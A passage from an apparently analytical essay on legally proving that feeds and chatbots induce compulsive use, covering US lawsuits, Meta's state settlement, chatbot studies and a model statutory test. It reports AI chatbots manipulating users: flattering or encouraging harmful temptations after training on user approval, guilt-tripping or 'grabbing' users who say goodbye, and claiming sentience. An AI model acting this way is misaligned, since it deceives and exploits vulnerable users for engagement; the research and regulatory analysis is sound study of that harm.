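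That reply works for notifications and like counts but is weaker for a learned policy, which affects people only by choosing which posts they see. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and nearby states, let claims proceed over the death of a ten-year-old girl to whom TikTok's algorithm had promoted a video of a choking "challenge". The court held that the algorithm's choices were TikTok's own expression, which Section 230 does not protect. But in *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, had treated matching users with posts as part of publishing.

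The reasoning in *Anderson* can also hurt plaintiffs, because if a ranking is the company's own expression, the company may claim First Amendment protection for it. A plaintiff could answer with Judge Davila's view that personalised feeds carry no message of their own, but that would undermine the argument she used to overcome the company's Section 230 defence.

Biedscheid's judgment has a similar difficulty. He held that Section 230 did not block the state's claim, because the claim concerned platform design and not users' posts. On the remedy, however, he said that autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendations were so closely tied to the presentation of content that Section 230 and the First Amendment might protect them. The two positions may be reconcilable, since making Meta pay for past harm interferes less with publishing than ordering changes to its future feed. Still, Meta could reasonably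 ask an appeal court why the judgment treated the same features as design when considering the claim and as content when considering the remedy.

Section 230 probably helps explain why nobody at these trials isolated the effect of a learned policy. A plaintiff who proves that infinite scroll caused the harm has a fairly safe case. Proof that the choice of clips caused it would be better evidence of induced compulsion, but would also give the company its best defence, Section 230. The least risky argument about ranking would concern the training target, because a company can stop rewarding watch time without judging any post. That change would still affect which posts people see, however, and a judge who shares Biedscheid's concerns might refuse to order it.

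### The states' settlement

The third proceeding was settled before a decision. Dozens of states had sued Meta in federal court, alleging harmful features that "drive compulsive use", in the words of the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The claims at trial rested on California's laws against unfair competition and false advertising and on the federal law protecting children's online privacy, among others, according to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial on 18 August. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the parties settled in the trial's second week.

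The states relied heavily on Meta's internal research and messages, according to the privacy group EPIC. Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026) reported that on the day before the settlement, the states showed an Instagram design director a slide that read "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine". It came from a presentation about government regulation that he had helped to write, but he said he did not remember writing the slide. The slide is relevant to Meta's attitude to the law and the size of a penalty, but not to whether Instagram induces compulsive use.

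Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Texas made a separate agreement for more than $1 billion. Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* puts the guaranteed part of the main settlement at $12 billion. Meta will owe further payments if its rivals become subject to similar rules. The strictest limits on teenagers also apply only then, which deals with the problem that troubled Biedscheid.

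Teenagers will generally get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta must also hide like counts by default, encourage breaks with prompts, and let teenagers switch to a non-personalised chronological feed. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the consent judgment, which makes these terms enforceable in court, on 26 August. Meta then had six months to change its products, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

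An independent auditor will assess Meta's compliance for five years by checking whether it keeps its promises, such as locking the apps at midnight. The audit will not measure whether fewer teenagers use the apps compulsively. The auditor could report full compliance even if every teenager who struggled to stop switched to TikTok when Meta's apps locked.

Of the terms, the chronological feed comes closest to a change of policy, and it could produce useful evidence. Meta will also pay for an independent research foundation and share consenting users' data with it. If researchers could offer the chronological feed prominently to a random half of willing participants, they could estimate its effect on sleep and unwanted use. They should do this after the other changes are in place, because if Meta introduces the time limits, the night-time lock and the new feed together and compulsive use falls,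 nobody will know which change was responsible.

Meta denied liability, and a settlement of this kind does not set a standard of care that other companies must meet. The settlement's size is also weak evidence, because a company may pay billions either because it expects to lose or to end years of litigation and embarrassing testimony.

### What the later cases add

Most of the individual lawsuits have ended in settlements or withdrawn claims. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reported that after K.G.M.'s trial, the next two teenagers whose cases the courts had selected settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district due for trial settled with every company. Jury selection for a second Los Angeles trial began on 28 October, with two claimants, a 16-year-old from Illinois and an 18-year-old from Mississippi.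 Both said they had started using YouTube at about three and the other apps at about nine. By 30 October Meta, TikTok and YouTube had settled with both, leaving only Snap to face the jury.

Those two claimants blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for their compulsive habits. In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a $25 billion penalty, but that case concerned what Meta had told Facebook users about privacy and hate speech, not compulsive use. Meta said it would appeal.

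| | K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube | New Mexico v. Meta | The states v. Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | Negligence and failure to warn | Unfair practices and public nuisance | Unfair competition, false advertising and children's privacy, among others |
| **Evidence of harm** | Harm to one person from design features | A school survey, published studies, clinicians and educators | Not decided |
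| **Evidence of knowledge** | Enough for punitive damages | Meta's research on teenagers, late-night use and "addictive-like" features | Meta's internal research and messages |
| **Finding** | Negligence and failure to warn were substantial factors | Meta contributed substantially to a public nuisance | None, and Meta denied liability |
| **Remedy** | $6 million | $375 million in penalties, a $567 million fund, and limits on time and notifications | Up to $17.1 billion, time limits, an optional chronological feed and an auditor |
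| **Change to the default ranking** | None | Refused, except for recommending minors to adults | None among the main terms |

The trials came closest to proving the first of the four elements that a test of induced compulsive use needs. Biedscheid found that many young people have great difficulty in stopping. Neither he nor the Los Angeles jury had to find that anyone used social media more than they would have chosen to. On causation, the courts compared the real world with one that had better warnings, more careful design or no social media. On the alternative, they heard Narayanan's list of other goals but no measurement of what pursuing those goals would achieve.

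This was enough for the claims in question, since the law of negligence did not require K.G.M. to prove more. But the verdicts would be poor authority for saying that a particular ranking induces compulsive use. Meta could remove infinite scroll and autoplay, keep training its ranking on the same signals, and truthfully say that no court had found the ranking alone harmful.

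## Can the same proof be made against chatbots?

Causation is easier to investigate for a chatbot than for a feed. A chatbot has no infinite scroll or autoplay that could contribute to compulsive use alongside its learned policy. People keep talking to it mostly because of what it writes, and an investigator can read that text and run the same model again to see whether it writes something similar. Compulsion is no easier to prove, and conflict with the user's own preferences may be harder to prove, because people also spend whole days with chatbots for work.

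### How a chatbot could learn to encourage dependence

Chatbots run on language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then usually pay people to compare the model's replies. They train a second model to predict those judgments, and adjust the chatbot until its replies score well. A company can replace the paid judges with its own users by rewarding replies that get a thumbs-up, lengthen the conversation or bring people back the next day. If lonely users respond in these ways to flattery and declarations of affection, training will produce more of both.

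In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users. Some of these users approved when a chatbot therapist encouraged a harmful temptation such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their temptations, while giving nearly everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change. Because the researchers designed the susceptible users, the experiment shows that such training can produce this behaviour but doesn't measure how often it does.

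Companies have since tried this kind of training on real people. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users too much. OpenAI said a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had helped weaken the signal that kept flattery in check.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its chatbot on the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. Meta chose this signal partly because it correlated with retention. Users whose share of replies with hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, giving hearts a small weight in training raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight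 raised it by 28%. The chatbot's tone became more bubbly, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell.

When training put too much weight on getting hearts from users, the chatbot began adding "Bye! Sending Love!" to its replies, probably because people often use a heart to end a conversation warmly. Saying goodbye is unlikely to prolong use. Evidence that a company trained on users' approval therefore doesn't show what the chatbot learned, and an auditor still has to examine how it behaves.

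Some developers have optimised for engagement directly. In 2023 Robert Irvine and colleagues at Chai, a companion app, reported that selecting replies by predicted engagement lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. People may have talked longer because they enjoyed the conversations more, so these figures are as ambiguous as watch time.

A company can also encourage attachment by giving a chatbot a personality and a memory of earlier conversations. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which examines teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, points out that the company keeps control of both. When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from the standard menu, users who had become attached to the older model protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying users. The protests are good evidence of attachment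 but weak evidence of compulsion, because people also protest when they lose things they value but don't use compulsively.

### What companion apps do when a user says goodbye

The clearest evidence against chatbots concerns how they respond when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested this on six companion apps, with 200 conversations per app. A language model played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the chatbot before sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people then classified the chatbot's reply.

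PolyBuzz's chatbots answered with emotional manipulation in 59% of cases, Talkie's in 57%, Replika's in 31%, Character.ai's in 26.5% and Chai's in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. Chai had the lowest rate of the other five despite its history of optimising for engagement. Its model may have changed since 2023, but the result is another reason not to infer a chatbot's behaviour from its training target.

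De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such answers keep people chatting. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and send a farewell. A computer randomly selected the reply, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Average time before leaving | Further messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| **A plain goodbye** | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
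| **"I want to say one more thing"** | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| **Pretending to grab the user's arm** | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| **Complaining that the user hasn't answered** | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| **"You're leaving already?"** | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| **"I exist solely for you"** | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Curiosity explained why people stayed when the chatbot hinted that there was more to say, and anger helped to explain the extra messages. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept typing, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. In one of their later experiments, the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app, much as Kleinberg and colleagues' model predicts for a product that induces too much compulsive use.

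This is unusually direct proof that a chatbot's wording can delay someone who is trying to leave, and a plain goodbye is a highly workable alternative. But the delay averaged less than a minute and a half, and the experimenters had told people when to say goodbye, so some may have been happy to stay. Nobody has yet shown that such replies, repeated every night for months, lead to compulsive use.

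An investigator also has to find out where the offending words came from. On apps such as Character.ai, users create many of the characters, so a clingy reply may come from another user's script as much as from the company's training. Running the same character on two models would separate these causes. Sometimes no model is involved. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) quotes a user who tried to delete an account and received a message appealing to "the love that we shared". If that was fixed text on a deletion screen, it was an ordinary dark pattern that a screenshot would be enough to prove.

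### What month-long trials have found

Fang, Liu and colleagues at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran one of the first long trials, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or by one of two voices, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. After four weeks and more than 300,000 messages, these conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use, according to the study's revised version of October 2025. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but lonely people may talk to chatbots more, so this correlation doesn't show that heavier use caused the harm. Sceptics of social media addiction raise the same objection. The trial also didn't vary what the model had been trained to do.

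Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closer to isolating the policy. They varied how "relationship-seeking" a model was, meaning how much it used humour, professed emotion, disclosed things about itself and showed interest in the user. To do this, they used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to change its behaviour by a chosen amount. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions, from cold to very warm but otherwise identical, for a short conversation every weekday for four weeks.

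The trial tested whether people's desire for an AI companion can diverge from how much they like it. On a 100-point scale, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones at the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. The warmer versions left people sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and that difference grew over the month. They also raised people's interest in seeking AI companionship in future by about 6 points. Moderate warmth had the largest effects, while the warmest version put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was somewhat less warm than the version with the largest effects.

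Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because they came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. That is not a diagnosis. The profile depends on whether a person's ratings rose or fell, so ordinary fluctuation will put some people in it. The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more person fitted the profile. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies rates of roughly 25% and 21%:

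$$\text{attributable fraction} \approx \frac{0.25-0.21}{0.25} \approx \frac{1}{6}$$

When people also used the warm version for emotional conversations, there was one extra case for every 11 people, with an odds ratio of 1.70. These figures imply rates of about 27% and 18%, so the attributable fraction rises to a third. Part of that increase comes from the topic, which users normally choose themselves outside an experiment. Neither fraction is high enough for a court that requires a doubled risk.

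The trial offers better evidence on the fourth element, a workable alternative. People rated the warm and cold versions as equally helpful, so a company could apparently make its chatbot less of a friend without making it less useful. The coldest version would be a poor choice, because 16% of people felt worse after saying goodbye to it, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the others. Removing memory looks less promising as a remedy, because access to earlier chats hardly affected most outcomes, and the warmer versions seemed to remember people even without it.

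Participants had to talk to the model on a fixed schedule, so the trial could not measure excess use. The warmer versions also did no detectable harm to emotional or social health. A follow-up could give people the warm or the moderately cool version, let them use it as much as they like, and ask each Sunday how much they want to use it in the coming week.

Other trials have the same limitation. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas in 12 sessions over three weeks. If the effect lasts, it could matter a great deal, because someone who finds friends more tiring has a reason to return to the chatbot. But the researchers set the number of sessions, so attendance can't show whether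 participants could control their use.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This result should make plaintiffs cautious, because a legal test that treated any lasting habit as a wrong would also apply to word games.

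### What transcripts and scripted users can prove

A chatbot's log contains the company's own output, word for word, whereas a feed's log lists thousands of clips that other people made, and the harm may come from their order. An investigator can take the conversation up to the point where a girl writes that she ought to be asleep, have the audited model and a comparison model each continue it 200 times, and count how often each tries to keep her talking. With 200 runs, a rate like Replika's 31% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The company must have kept the old model and whatever instructions and memories it received, or the investigator will be testing a different policy.

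The choice of scripted users matters more than their number. If a chatbot behaves badly only with the most susceptible 2% of users, as in Williams and colleagues' simulation, then 200 scripted users who represent the general public will include about four such people. An auditor should write extra scripts for users who are lonely, easily led or trying to cut down, and compare the chatbot's replies with those it gives to otherwise identical users without these traits.

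Automated scoring reduces the work such audits take. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for undesirable behaviour in AI, includes instructions for spotting "engagement hooks", tactics that prolong a conversation, encourage return visits or foster emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. Examples include cliffhangers, guilt about the user's absence and promises to be always available. The instructions make an exception for users who explicitly ask for a companion. That is sensible for a general assistant, but it could excuse the companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues examined. A high score also shows only that the model used these tactics, without showing whether they made users stay.

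Some chatbot prompts that encourage further use are hard to tell from good service. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) counts output that steers users towards prolonged or repeated interaction as a dark pattern. A request to report back tomorrow would fit, but a good physiotherapist asks for the same thing. The difference is whether the patient needs the next appointment, which cannot be determined from the wording of the request alone.

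Real transcripts add evidence about people, though it is mostly correlational. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed the chats of people, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest was over 50% longer. Someone falling in love may keep talking whatever the chatbot replies, so these figures can help researchers choose which replies to test in an experiment, but they do not show that the replies caused the extra use.

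### What chatbot laws require

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. An earlier version would have made companies take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". Legislators removed that duty, which would also have covered a chatbot that people used more because it had improved. Under the final law, companies must remind users they know to be minors to take a break and that the chatbot is not human, at least every three hours of continuing use. New York's law on AI companions also requires periodic reminders that the user isn't talking to a person.

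A three-hour reminder won't reach anyone who opens the app forty times a day for five minutes each time. In Yang and colleagues' TikTok data, the people most likely to be addicted came back more often than those least likely to be, but their sessions were not longer.

Washington State's House Bill 2225, from 2026, addresses what chatbots say. It targets "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors, including simulated distress when a user wants to end a conversation. A regulator could test for this by sending a chatbot scripted goodbyes, without having to diagnose any user.

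China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft would bar providers from making addiction or dependence a design goal and from obstructing users who want to leave an emotional companion. It also calls for a reminder after two hours of continuous use. The ban on obstructing exits is easy to test, but the ban on a design goal is harder to enforce because it requires proof of the provider's purpose.

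The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's judgment against Meta also covers chatbots, but not dependence on them. Judge Biedscheid noted Meta's "exasperated surprise" that teenagers did not use its chatbots as instructed, and held that such misuse was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". That reasoning would help a claimant who had to prove that dependence was foreseeable. He ordered Meta to prevent romantic or sexualised conversations between its chatbots and users under 18, and to stop adults from simulating or discussing such interactions with minors. The judgment's section on addiction does not mention chatbots, and its orders do not apply to WhatsApp, where Meta also offers a chatbot.

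Section 230 should be less of an obstacle for chatbots than for feeds, because the company's own model writes the replies. A company could still invoke Section 230 for characters that users wrote, or argue that the chatbot's replies are protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat a companion chatbot's output as speech, and let product-liability claims over a teenager's death proceed.

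In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had designed GPT-4o to "foster psychological dependency". OpenAI denied causing his death and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that the complaint quoted his chats selectively. Both sides relied on the same transcripts, so a court in such a case needs the complete log and an expert who can test whether another version of the model would have answered differently.

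## How could the elements be written into one enforceable test?

A statute could require companies to take part in an experiment when their own logs show warning signs, and to justify their policy if the experiment shows that the policy causes unwanted use and harm. No existing law on compulsive use works this way. But other areas of law already attach consequences to a measured number, and drafters can learn from how those laws have worked.

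### Legal tests that already use numbers

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the federal ban on discrimination at work. Its four-fifths rule, which dates from 1978, is a numerical test for hiring procedures. Under the EEOC's *Information on impact* (2010), officials compare the share of applicants an employer selects from each racial, ethnic or sex group. If one group's share is less than 80% of the highest group's, officials generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. In an example from HR-Guide's *EEO*, 50% of white applicants pass a test but only 30% of African-American applicants do. The second rate is 60% of the first, so the test fails the rule.

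Under the rule, a smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it comes from only a few applicants. Officials may also sometimes infer an adverse impact from an employer's failure to keep the necessary records.

Failing the rule does not settle the case. Once a plaintiff shows that a selection procedure causes a disparate impact, the employer must prove that the procedure is job-related and necessary for the business. Even if the employer does, according to HR-Guide, the plaintiff can win by showing that it refused an alternative that would have met its legitimate needs without the impact. This burden-shifting suits learned policies because the plaintiff doesn't have to explain why the procedure produces the impact. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how the same requirements may apply to AI hiring tools.

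The four-fifths rule may not last. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines containing it in November, with effect from January 2027. Burden-shifting would survive because Congress wrote it into the statute. However, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, a Justice Department opinion takes the position that selection procedures are "presumptively job-related", which would relieve employers of much of their burden. A legislature that wants a lasting test of compulsive use should therefore put the thresholds in the statute and state exactly what the company must prove.

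A company can pass a numerical test by cheating, as Volkswagen did with vehicle emissions. Every vehicle sold in the United States needs a certificate that it meets federal standards, as the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains. Volkswagen installed software that detected an official test and ran the full emission controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The EPA then wrote to manufacturers that it would add checks for such "defeat devices", as Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports.

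European law also bans defeat devices, and the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the ban broadly in December 2020. Sidley's *European Court of Justice Ruling on Defeat Devices in Diesel Vehicles* (2021) reports that software that improves emission controls during approval tests is a defeat device even if the same improvement occasionally happens in normal driving. Protecting the engine from ageing or clogging did not justify using one. A test for feeds needs a similar ban so that a regulator can punish cheating without first proving what harm it concealed.

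The EU's audit rules for the largest platforms are closer in subject. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires auditors to reach a "reasonable level of assurance", which is high but not absolute confidence. Before they start, auditors must choose their methods and a materiality threshold, the size of error that would change their conclusions. They must select samples without interference from the company, and they can run experiments. Supplying a misleading test environment counts as a misstatement by the company.

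All of this is worth copying except the rule that auditors must base their criteria on benchmarks the company gives them. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. It also points out that the Digital Services Act sets no specific threshold for evidence, and that auditors who depend on a platform financially may favour it. The auditor in Meta's settlement with the states will check only whether Meta keeps its promises.

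Proposals to regulate "amplification" had a drafting problem that a test of compulsive use could easily repeat. In *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) imagine a judge who must decide whether a platform amplified a defamatory article. The judge would need a baseline to compare against, and no baseline is neutral. Even a chronological feed favours accounts that post often. Somebody would then have to estimate how far the article would have spread under the baseline, and the judge would need a threshold, such as 10% more readers. The paper suggests replacing the word with an explicit comparison, such as that an item had a given percentage more reach under one system than under another. A test of compulsive use can do the same by naming the two systems to be compared and the size of the difference that matters.

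### A model clause

The clause below is an illustration, not the text of any law or bill. Its numbers are starting points for argument.

An Act could require any company with at least one million monthly users in the state to report each quarter what share of users in each age group show two or more of three warning signs: using the service between midnight and 5 a.m. on at least three nights a week, overriding their own time limit at least three times a week, and returning within a week of deleting the app. The regulator could order a test if the share in any age group exceeded 5%, and could also select companies for testing at random. An independent tester, appointed by the regulator and paid by the company, would randomly assign consenting users to the current policy or a comparison policy for at least 12 weeks. The regulator would fix the comparison policy, the measures and the size of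 the groups beforehand. The company would fail if its current policy raised average excess use (actual use minus the amount users choose in advance each week) by at least 10 minutes a day, to a level of at least 10 minutes, and also raised the share of users who experience disruption by at least 2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for each increase would have to exclude zero. Disruption means that a user struggles to control their use of the service, and that this use substantially disrupts sleep, education, work or relationships. For users under 16, the increase in disruption would be sufficient for failure. A company that failed would breach the Act unless it proved, on the balance of probabilities, either that no workable policy would pass or that most users prefer the current policy after trying both and seeing their own results, including most of those whose excess use is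 at least 30 minutes a day. It could not rely on user preference for users under 16. A policy is workable if the company can run it at reasonable cost, not counting revenue lost because excess use falls, and most users would still find the service worth using. A company in breach would have to change its policy and pass a second test within six months. If it failed, it would pay a yearly penalty for each additional case of disruption above the 2-point threshold. Adults could still choose the old policy, with effect from the next day. The company would also have to keep a copy of every policy it uses and not treat users differently because they are in a test. If it broke this rule, a court could presume that it had failed the test.

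The screening threshold can be low because crossing it leads only to an experiment. Many contented users will show two warning signs, but that doesn't matter at this stage.

The justification stage is harder on companies than discrimination law, which requires the person suing an employer to find a less harmful alternative. Here the regulator has already proposed one, the comparison policy, and the company knows what it would cost to run. The rule about lost revenue stops a company from arguing that it cannot afford to give up compulsive use, an argument that would otherwise give the most compulsive service the best defence.

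The table sets out the evidence for the screening stage and for each of the four elements.

| Element | Evidence required | Who produces it | Standard of proof | Main source of error | Field that supplies the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Screening** | Share of users with warning signs | The company, from its logs | Enough to justify a test, but not a finding of breach | Contented users show the signs, and a company can hide them | Gambling regulation |
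| **Compulsive use** | Interviews by clinicians who don't know which policy each user had | The tester | Balance of probabilities | There is no agreed diagnosis | Addiction research |
| **Conflict with preferences** | Weekly targets set in advance, compared with logged use | The tester, with the company's logs | Balance of probabilities | Guilt, habit and teenagers' unsettled preferences distort the targets | Behavioural economics |
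| **Causation by the policy** | Random assignment, with the same interface and stock of clips | The tester | Balance of probabilities, with a 95% interval that excludes zero | Too few participants, and effects that spread between users | Experimental statistics and algorithm audits |
| **Workable alternative** | Users' ratings and choices, and running costs | The regulator proposes a policy, and the company must prove that none is workable | Balance of probabilities, with the burden on the company | The company exaggerates the cost or runs the alternative badly | Product liability and discrimination law |

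### The short-video app under the clause

Suppose that the short-video app has 500,000 users aged 16 and 17 in the state, and that 7% of them show two warning signs. That exceeds 5%, so the regulator orders a test. For the comparison policy it chooses the company's own model, retrained to count minutes beyond a user's chosen limit against a clip. Autoplay and notifications stay the same. The tester assigns 1,000 consenting users to each policy, with these invented results:

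| | Current policy | Comparison policy | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual use (minutes a day)** | 90 | 70 | 20 | 15 to 25 |
| **Preferred use (minutes a day)** | 60 | 60 | 0 | −4 to 4 |
| **Excess use (minutes a day)** | 30 | 10 | 20 | 15 to 25 |
| **Users with disruption** | 9% | 6% | 3 points | 0.7 to 5.3 points |

The interval for disruption comes from the usual formula for the difference between two shares:

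$$0.03 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.09\times0.91}{1000}+\frac{0.06\times0.94}{1000}} \approx 0.03 \pm 0.023$$

The intervals for minutes also depend on how much users differ from each other. They are based on assumed standard deviations of 60 minutes for actual and excess use and 45 minutes for preferred use.

Excess use rises by 20 minutes to 30 minutes, disruption rises by 3 points, and both intervals exclude zero. The company fails the test, but the result depends heavily on how the statute uses the threshold. A stricter law might require the whole interval to lie above the threshold, as the last two columns show.

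| Threshold for disruption | Does the company fail under the clause? | Under the stricter rule, with 1,000 users per group? | Under the stricter rule, with 5,000 per group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5 points** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **1 point** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **2 points** | Yes | No | No, narrowly |
| **4 points** | No | No | No |

The stricter rule would require about a 97.5% chance that the true increase is at least 2 points, much more than the balance of probabilities requires. If a court had no other evidence about the policy, the result from 1,000 users per group would imply roughly an 80% chance, which is enough for a civil claim. The stricter rule may suit a punitive penalty but not an order to change a feed.

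The regulator should also require large groups, because small tests favour the company. With 1,000 users per group, a policy that truly adds 3 points would go undetected about 28% of the time because the interval would include zero. If the tester used only the questionnaire described earlier, the questionnaire's errors would shrink the measured increase from 3 points to 2.1, which barely reaches the threshold.

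The company now has to justify its policy. It argues that the comparison feed is unworkable because viewing fell by 22%, but the lost viewing was time that users had not wanted to spend, so it does not count under the clause. If 88% of users call the current feed worth using and 86% say the same of the comparison feed, this defence fails. To test the defence based on users' preferences, users try each feed for two weeks and choose one. If 45% choose the current feed, that defence fails too. If 70% chose it, including most of those with at least half an hour of daily excess, the company would win, even though its policy had caused disruption. That result is uncomfortable, but the alternative is to overrule people who have tried both feeds and seen the figures.

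The company has six months to fix the policy. It might use the comparison policy, switch off autoplay for users who set limits, or make a change the regulator hadn't considered. If a second test still finds a 3-point increase, the policy is causing about 15,000 additional cases among the 500,000 users, 5,000 of them above the threshold. At $2,000 a case, the penalty would be $10 million a year. Because the company pays only for cases above the threshold, the penalty is small just above it and grows with the harm.

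A user with disruption who sued on the same evidence might lose, because the attributable fraction may be only a third. The regulator can still win, since it doesn't need to show which users the policy harmed. More data can strengthen the regulator's case and weaken the user's, unless she can show that the policy affected her more than most. With 1,000 users per group, the 95% interval for the attributable fraction runs from 9% to 51%, so she can at least say that the experiment hasn't ruled out a half. With 5,000 per group and the same rates, the interval runs from 23% to 42%, and she can no longer say this. She could still use the result to prove general causation, which is often the most expensive part of such a claim.

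### Could a company game the test?

A regulator that publishes a metric gives companies a target, and *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) shows that they can improve their scores without reducing the harm. The screening stage is the easiest part of the clause to game. A company could remove its time-limit tool, so that nobody can override a limit, or make the app tedious to delete. Random selection for testing is the main protection, because a company then cannot avoid an experiment by making its logs look clean.

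A company could also manipulate the measure of preferred use. If the app suggests a daily limit of 90 minutes, many users will accept it, and their excess use will disappear from the figures although nothing else has changed. The tester should therefore ask users for their weekly target outside the app, in the same words for both groups. Requiring evidence of disruption as well doesn't prevent this, because a company fails only if it exceeds both limits. If disruption rises without any excess use, the regulator should check how the targets were set.

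A company ordered to add a safeguard could also technically comply while protecting its viewing figures. *Agentic AI* (2026) cites a report that YouTube designed safety systems, introduced under regulatory pressure, in ways that limited their effect on watch time. The clause doesn't order any particular safeguard, and a company that added a weak one would still face the same result in the second test.

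A company would find it harder than Volkswagen did to change its behaviour under audit if the tester kept secret which users were in the current-policy group. The company needs to know which users to move to the comparison policy, but the others keep the feed they already have, so it doesn't need their names. The tester can collect their answers and screen time outside the app. The company then couldn't single out that group for a gentler feed. It could make the feed gentler for everyone during the test, but use would fall when the test began and rise when it ended, and both changes would appear in the logs.

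The company can more easily manipulate the comparison group's feed, because it knows who is in the group. It could make the feed more gripping to narrow the measured difference, or dull to support the claim that the alternative is unworkable. The tester therefore has to check the comparison policy against a stored copy and sample what it recommends. Burnat and Davidson report that Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, has proposed collecting safety metrics while platforms test their recommender systems. Those tests would need the same precautions, because the platforms run them.

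### Would it punish small firms and popular products?

Experiments are expensive for small companies, and sometimes impossible. A tester needs about 2,550 people in each group to have an 80% chance of getting an interval that excludes zero when disruption rises from 6% to 8%. If one user in ten agrees to take part, the company needs about 51,000 eligible users. Interviews by clinicians add to the cost. Even routine paperwork is expensive when many companies must do it. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC has estimated that the annual workforce reports it requires from private employers with at least 100 staff cost them about $273 million a year in total.

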